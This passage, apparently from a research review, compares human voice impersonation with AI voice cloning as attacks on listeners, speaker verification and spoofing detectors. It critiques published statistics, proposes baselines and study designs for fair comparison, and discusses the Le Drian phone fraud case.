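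Zaman and Unoki trained simple classifiers on 40 clips and tested them on 100. The best result was 71%, compared with 70% for the listeners in Zaman's experiment. They describe this as surpassing human performance, but the difference is one clip, and the 95% confidence interval around 71% runs from about 61% to 79%.

The 71% was also the best result from 12 combinations of filters, time windows and classifiers, which averaged 65%. A method that is right 65% of the time would get at least 71 out of 100 right by luck about one time in eight, and there were 12 attempts here, though they were not independent. One classifier, k-nearest neighbours, was the best of the three on whole clips and the worst on one-second windows. That could be a real effect, but small samples can also produce such reversals. The classifiers had 30,720 numbers for each whole clip but only 40 examples from which to learn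 which numbers mattered.

The test clips were also unevenly spread across targets. The per-target accuracy percentages in Zaman's dissertation imply that 36 of the 100 clips were for one target, while four targets had only two clips each. Zaman suggests that one of those four had less skilled imitators and another had more skilled ones, but two clips per target are too few to show that.

The classifiers had also learned from labelled imitations, whereas the listeners had heard only genuine speech before the test. Zaman's dissertation contains a fairer comparison, using methods that learn what genuine speech is like and flag anything unusual. The best of 24 combinations of method and sound quality, which used "warmth", reached 64%. Warmth depends heavily on low frequencies, which a microphone or a room can change as easily as the person speaking can.

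### Is human imitation harder to detect than AI speech?

Zaman and Unoki begin their paper by stating that human imitation is harder to detect than AI-generated speech, for both listeners and machines. Their experiment included no AI speech, so the claim depends on other evidence.

If anything, the evidence suggests that listeners find clones harder to detect than human imitations. Zaman's listeners were better at telling imitations from genuine speech (a d-prime of 1.09) than other listeners were at telling clones from real voices (0.0 to 0.7 in four experiments). The tasks were different, and Zaman's listeners had first learned the targets' voices, so this doesn't prove that clones are harder to detect, but it doesn't support the claim that they are easier either.

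The main evidence on machines is the fall from 95.5% to 61.3%, but detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 do badly on many kinds of new recording, including AI speech. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) collected 17 hours of AI fakes of politicians and celebrities from the internet, along with genuine recordings of the same people. Their best detector had an EER of 34%, about the same as Zaman's on human imitations, and every version of LCNN they tried had an EER above 60%. A large drop on clips from the internet is therefore not specific to human imitation.

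A detector can do badly on new data because it is harder or merely because it is different from the training data. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, separate the two by also training a detector on the new data. If $E(A \to B)$ is the EER of a detector trained on collection *A* and tested on collection *B*, then

$$E(A \to B) - E(A \to A) = \underbrace{E(B \to B) - E(A \to A)}_{\text{harder}} + \underbrace{E(A \to B) - E(B \to B)}_{\text{different}}$$

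When they applied this formula to the AI fakes from the internet, difference accounted for almost the entire increase. Detectors trained on those fakes caught them about as well as other detectors caught the ASVspoof ones. The same formula works for the results on human imitations. In the table, *A* is ASVspoof 2019, and the figures are in percentage points of EER. The last two rows are calculated from the published error rates.

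| New data | Detector | Total increase | Harder | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fakes from the internet | Four detectors | 30 to 78 | −6 to 0 | 30 to 80 |
| Zaman's imitations | LCNN, mel-spectrogram | 29 | 17 | 12 |
| Gu and colleagues' imitations | AASIST | 46 | 23 | 23 |

By this measure, human imitations are harder for machines than the synthetic speech in ASVspoof 2019, not just unfamiliar. Results from pretrained detectors also suggest that human imitations differ from AI fakes. *A robust audio deepfake detection system via multi-view feature* (2024) reports an EER of 27.5% on the AI fakes from the internet for a detector that used HuBERT, a model pretrained on large amounts of speech. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, detectors that used HuBERT had EERs of 60% to 65% on human imitations. Pretraining seems to help detectors with fakes from unfamiliar AI systems but not with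 human imitations.

The small amount of training data may explain part of the apparent difficulty, though. Gu and colleagues had about 4,300 training clips, compared with about 25,000 in ASVspoof 2019. ASVspoof 2019 is also unusually easy because the length of the silence at the start of a clip reveals whether it is fake. A detector can score almost perfectly using only the length of the silence, so Müller, Evans and colleagues removed the silences.

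The larger problem is that the synthetic speech came from synthesisers of 2019 or earlier, while the imitations came from skilled professionals. Researchers still use the collection, and *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes detectors trained on nothing else. None of these experiments compared the professionals with current clones of the same targets, in similar recordings, using detectors trained on equal amounts of imitated and cloned speech, which would be a fair test. Newer training data may not settle the matter either. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025), adding the more recent ASVspoof 5 collection improved detection on some test sets and worsened it on others.

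### Imitated speech or the wrong speaker?

A detector trained on imitations also checks whether a speaker is imitating someone, while a bank needs to know whether the caller is the customer. If an impersonator stops imitating and speaks normally, the detector should classify the speech as genuine, but the bank should still refuse the call. If a customer puts on a silly voice, the detector might flag it even though the right person is speaking.

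Zaman counts the target's speech as genuine, while Gu and colleagues count the performer's own voice. A detector trained on Zaman's collection may learn to recognise ten famous people, which is close to speaker verification. A detector trained on Gu and colleagues' collection may learn what performing sounds like, and could then miss an impersonator who performs less obviously.

An imitation detector could still be useful when nobody has a reliable recording of the supposed speaker. When recordings exist, as they do for customers and public figures, using them makes more sense. *Profiling the Voice* (2026) provides a collection for training detectors on the speech of ten public figures. A detector that has learned how one person pronounces individual sounds might reject a human impersonator as well as a clone, but all the fakes in the collection are synthetic.

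Neither Zaman nor Gu and colleagues ran their imitations through speaker verification. Verification software might have easily rejected some of the imitations their detectors missed, because the performer's voice was still too different from the target's. An imitation detector would add protection only if it caught imitations that verification accepts.

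## How should human impersonation be used as a baseline for machine attacks?

Suppose a voice clone gets past a bank's verification software in 60% of attempts. Some attackers could already get in by imitating the customer themselves, so measuring the danger cloning has added requires a baseline of how often attackers succeed without it. Cloning adds 10 percentage points if they already succeeded half the time, but nearly 60 if they almost never did.

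### A ladder of attackers

People differ too much in skill and opportunity for a single human baseline to be enough, so the table sets out five levels.

| Rung | Who or what speaks | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-effort attempt | A wrong speaker in their normal voice | How often does a stranger get accepted anyway? |
| Untrained impersonator | An ordinary person imitating a target they didn't pick | What does cloning add for somebody with no special skill? |
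| Best of many amateurs | The best performers from a large pool, or people paired with targets who sound like them | What does it add for somebody who can recruit widely or choose among victims? |
| Professional impersonator | Someone who imitates people for a living | What does it add for somebody who can hire talent? |
| Voice clone | Software | What does the tool achieve? |

The right human baseline depends on who would otherwise have carried out the attack and whether they could choose their target. Comparing clones only with professional impersonators will understate what cloning gives to ordinary people, few of whom could have hired a professional.

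The human rungs are ordered by skill and organisation, so a higher rung does not always mean more success. A customer's brother speaking in his normal voice may do better than a stranger who has practised for a week. Trying to imitate can even backfire, as it did when Vestman and colleagues tested volunteers with their closest targets. Researchers therefore need to measure the zero-effort rate with the same people and targets, rather than borrow it from a standard test.

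### Measuring people and machines in the same way

Farrús, Wagner and colleagues (2010) studied both human imitation and machine voice conversion in *Automatic Speaker Recognition as a Measurement of Voice Imitation and Conversion*, but measured them differently. They tested professional impersonators in speaker identification experiments using prosodic features, and converted voices with a recognition system based on the spectrum. Identification errors rose in both cases, especially when the software converted a man's voice to a woman's or the reverse.

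The two increases in identification error can't be fairly compared, because Farrús and colleagues tested each method on features that it changes readily. Professional impersonators find prosody relatively easy to change, whereas voice conversion mainly replaces the timbre and keeps the original speaker's pitch movements. If the tests had been swapped, both methods might have looked much weaker. A higher identification error also doesn't prove that an attack worked, since a system can fail to recognise a speaker without mistaking that speaker for the target.

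Gao, Lian and colleagues (2020) came closer to a matched test in *Detection and Evaluation of human and machine generated speech in spoofing attacks*, where they ran both kinds of attack on the same neural verification system, trained on VoxCeleb2. The human imitations came from YouTube clips of television and talk shows in which professionals mimicked politicians, and the synthetic speech came from 13 methods in the ASVspoof 2019 collection.

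| Wrong-speaker recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Other politicians in their normal voices | 1.7% |
| Impersonators in their normal voices | 5.2% |
| Impersonators imitating the politicians | 11.4% |
| Synthetic speech, all methods together | 21.4% |
| Synthetic speech, least successful method | 5.0% |
| Synthetic speech, most successful method | 50.5% |

Because the tests of human voices all used the same genuine recordings, a threshold that accepts 5.2% of the impersonators' normal speech would accept at least 11.4% of their imitations. Imitating therefore added at least 6 percentage points. Measured from the 1.7% for other politicians, the gain would have looked closer to 10 points. Some of the impersonators probably did naturally sound a little like their targets, since 5.2% is three times the rate for other politicians, although Gao and colleagues take that figure as evidence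 that they did not.

Nine of the 13 synthetic methods did better than the professionals, and four did slightly or considerably worse. The comparison is only partly matched because the synthetic speech copied different people in different recording conditions. Gao and colleagues give no zero-effort rate for those people, so some of the 21.4% may come from voices the system confused anyway. This is still the closest thing to a test of professionals on current software, although the system and the synthesisers are several years old.

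### Why 80 minus 40 is not 40

Most other researchers have tested either people or clones. The next table arranges some of their results by task.

| Task | Human impersonation | Voice clones |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners judge whether two clips come from one person | 2 of 12 professional impersonations deceived most listeners (Stevenage and colleagues) | The median listener accepted 83% (Barrington and colleagues); listeners accepted 59% on average (Tang and Groh) |
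| Listeners judge whether one clip is genuine | 40% of professional imitations passed (Zaman) | 39% passed (Barrington and colleagues); 68% passed (Wang and colleagues) |
| Verification software accepts or rejects a clip | An older system accepted 44% from the best six of 176 amateurs (Panjwani and Prakash) | A newer system accepted 81% to 91% of text-to-speech clones (Wang and colleagues) |

Zaman's listeners accepted 40% of imitations, and Barrington and colleagues' listeners matched roughly 80% of clones to the target. The 40-point difference can't be attributed to cloning alone, because Zaman's listeners were trying to catch imitations of voices they had studied, while Barrington and colleagues' were comparing pairs of unfamiliar voices without any warning.

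Subtracting the same 40% from the 39% of Barrington and colleagues' clones that passed as real would reverse the conclusion, suggesting that cloning adds nothing. This comparison is no more valid than the other one, because noticing that a voice belongs to the wrong person is a different task from noticing that it is synthetic.

The listeners also differed in how much they trusted what they heard. More trusting listeners with the same ability as Zaman's could have accepted about 71% of the same imitations, which would remove most of the 40-point gap.

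Zaman's experiment has no floor either, because the listeners never heard the imitators' normal voices. Tang and Groh's experiment on clones is a better model. It included clones of the wrong person as well as pairs of real recordings. Listeners said "same speaker" for 27% of those clones, almost the same rate as for real recordings of two different people, so artificial speech did not make them more likely to hear a match. They also said "same speaker" for 91% of pairs taken from a single recording, compared with 69% of pairs from separate recordings of one person, which shows how much a change of recording can affect the answer.

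### What a clone adds at one threshold

Once everybody faces the same system at the same threshold, the sums are simple. All the acceptance rates in this example are invented.

| Rung | False acceptance rate | What the clone adds | Clone's rate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-effort attempt | 1% | 59 points | 60 |
| Untrained impersonator | 2% | 58 points | 30 |
| Professional impersonator | 8% | 52 points | 7.5 |
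| Best of many amateurs | 12% | 48 points | 5 |
| Voice clone | 60% | | |

When a clone succeeds this often, the difference in percentage points is large whichever human baseline is used, but the ratio varies much more. Depending on the baseline, a journalist could truthfully write that cloning makes success 60 times or 5 times as likely, so the ratio means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

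For a weaker clone, the conclusion can depend on the choice of baseline. If the system accepted only 10% of clones, that rate would be 9 percentage points higher than for zero-effort attempts, 8 higher than for untrained impersonators, and 2 higher than for professionals, but 2 lower than for the best amateurs. Two of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested accepted FreeVC's clones at about this rate.

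The best amateurs' imitations need to be compared with their own normal voices, because they may already sound like their targets. If the system accepted those normal voices 7% of the time, 6 of the 11 percentage points between the best amateurs and ordinary wrong speakers would come from choosing people who already sounded like their targets, and only 5 from imitation.

### How many impersonators are enough?

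An experiment in which every impersonator fails may still say little about impersonators in general. If a share *p* of people could succeed, the chance that *n* randomly chosen people all fail is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For six people, the number in the Finnish experiment, this gives

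$$1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

With six failures out of six, the true success rate could still be as high as about 39%. If 100 people tried and all failed, that limit would fall to about 3%. Bringing it below 1% would require 299 people, all of whom failed.

More attempts by the same people do not solve the problem. If six people each tried 100 times and always failed, putting 600 into the formula would give a limit of 0.5%, but that treats each attempt as if a different person had made it. Those six might all have had unsuitable voices, and a seventh person might succeed straight away. Large numbers of comparisons can mislead for the same reason. Gao and colleagues made 37,554 comparisons between imitations and targets using only 981 imitated clips, an average of about 38 comparisons per clip.

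Impersonators should therefore be the unit of analysis. Researchers would calculate a success rate for each person, then look at the average and the spread. This keeps one prolific volunteer from dominating the average and shows whether one gifted mimic did much better than the rest. For clones, the matching unit is the person whose voice is copied, because one program copies all the voices. Listeners vary too, and some give far more judgements than others. In Tang and Groh's experiment, the ten most active of 1,290 listeners gave 30% of the judgements.

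### A fair comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to cover the full range of human impersonation ability. A study that did might recruit 100 amateurs and as many professionals as it could find, and assign each of them several targets at random, since professionals would otherwise choose the voices they already do best. A separate part of the study could let people choose their targets, to measure how well they imitate the voice that suits them best out of many. The targets would ideally be ordinary people, so that their relatives could serve as listeners.

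Each test sentence would exist in five versions:

- the target speaking
- the impersonator speaking normally
- the impersonator imitating the target
- a clone of the target
- a clone of somebody else

The listeners or the software would compare every version with a separate genuine recording of the target.

Equal exposure is harder to define. Software can make a clone from 15 seconds of speech, while a person may need hours of listening and practice, so it would make sense to test several levels of exposure. Vestman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which impersonators first spoke as a public figure without knowing which words the researchers had in mind, then saw the text, and finally heard a recording. A new study could give both people and software 15 seconds of the target's speech and later several minutes, with more practice time for the people at each stage. It would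 also have to allow both the same number of takes, because comparing the best of three clones with an impersonator's only attempt would favor the software.

The cloned and human recordings need to be sent over the same channel, such as an ordinary telephone connection. If the clones are supplied as clean files and the impersonations come over a noisy line, the results partly reflect the difference in audio quality. An attacker might also play a clone through a loudspeaker, which can leave traces in the audio, so the researchers would have to decide which kind of attack they are studying.

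The same listeners would judge human impersonators and clones in random order, some after a warning and some without one. If separate groups judged each, a difference between the listeners could easily look like a difference between impersonators and clones. Wang and colleagues found that the success of clones varied by about 11% with listeners' background in voice cloning and their opinions of it.

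To test software, the researchers would set each threshold in advance, using recordings of other speakers. They would report results with and without a spoofing detector, because a detector can change which attack succeeds more often. In another invented example, verification accepts 60% of clones and 8% of professional imitations, and a detector then stops 90% of the accepted clones but only 10% of the accepted imitations. That would let through 6% of clones and 7.2% of imitations. In practice, detectors trained on synthetic speech tend to miss human imitation.

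### What a success rate leaves out

*Hello, It's Me* (2021), a study of speech synthesis attacks, describes human impersonation as effective but limited, because it takes a lot of effort and depends on talent. It reports that impersonation has defeated the bank HSBC's voice recognition. Its claim that well-crafted impersonations reliably fool such systems is too strong, given how many failed in experiments. But the paper is right that talent is a limit, since few impersonators succeed and those who do can imitate only some voices.

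Cloning is cheap by comparison. Wang and colleagues report that ElevenLabs' service costs about 5 dollars for 30 minutes of audio. Barrington and colleagues report that in January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A magician had made the recording for 150 dollars.

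A professional impersonator could have recorded the Biden message, and the telephone company could have delivered it to just as many people, so cloning mainly removed the need to find someone who could imitate him. Cloning matters more when every call requires a different voice. The Finnish professional Leskelä studied had a repertoire of more than 120 voices, which is large for a person, but Wang and colleagues cloned more than 7,000.

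Success rates for recorded clips also don't measure performance in conversation. On a live call, an impersonator has to keep up the voice while thinking of answers, and may slip when surprised. The attacker also has to know what the target would know, whether the voice is imitated or cloned.

### A minister on the telephone

In 2015 and 2016, fraudsters posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked wealthy people for money for supposedly secret state operations. According to the French news agency AFP, they contacted more than 150 targets by phone and video link, and three lost a total of about 65 million dollars. The Turkish businessman Inan Kirac sent more than 47 million dollars, believing it was a ransom for two journalists held in Syria. The Aga Khan, spiritual leader of the Ismaili Muslims, sent 20 million euros. Press estimates before the verdict were higher,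 at 77.5 million euros in The Irish Times' *Aga Khan among victims of audacious French ‘scam of the century’* and 80 million in the BBC's *The fake French minister in a silicone mask who stole millions*.

A Paris court convicted Gilbert Chikli and Anthony Lasarevitsch in March 2020, as DW's *France* (2020) reports. Both had denied the charges. An appeal court later reduced Chikli's sentence from 11 years to 10 and upheld Lasarevitsch's seven-year sentence.

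The case is famous for the silicone mask of Le Drian that one of the group wore on video calls. But investigators said the people who paid had only been in contact by telephone, according to George Herald's *Seven to stand trial over French fake politician scam* (2019). Press accounts mention no voice software, and voice analyses helped convince investigators that Chikli had led the fraud. In a news story preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to articles, Le Drian said the fraudsters "did a good imitation of my voice".

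Three successes were enough for the fraudsters, but at most 2% of the targets paid, which would have looked like a failure in an experiment. If each target had a 2% chance of paying, a study with six targets would find no successes about 89% of the time.

It is also unclear how much the voice contributed. Le Drian was not especially well known outside France, which apparently made the fake more believable, according to the BBC report summarised in Mediapart's *Paris trial opens massive fraud involving fake French minister*. Victims who had hardly ever heard him had little to compare the caller with. The request also had to make sense to them. A defence minister might plausibly call about ransoms and secret operations, but the fraudsters got nothing from Tunisia's defence ministry when they demanded payment for four attack helicopters that nobody had ordered.

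The Le Drian case includes no zero-effort attempt, in which a fraudster tells the same story in his normal voice. If such attempts had worked as often as the impersonation, even a perfect clone of Le Drian's voice would have added nothing. A clone of a daughter's voice might add far more in a call to a parent who knows her voice well and would hang up on a stranger.

Wang and colleagues mention two frauds in which criminals used voice cloning, one for $243,000 in 2019 and one for $35 million in 2021. The false minister took more than both combined. But famous cases are a poor sample, and we would also need to count the calls that failed to know whether cloning has made such fraud more successful.
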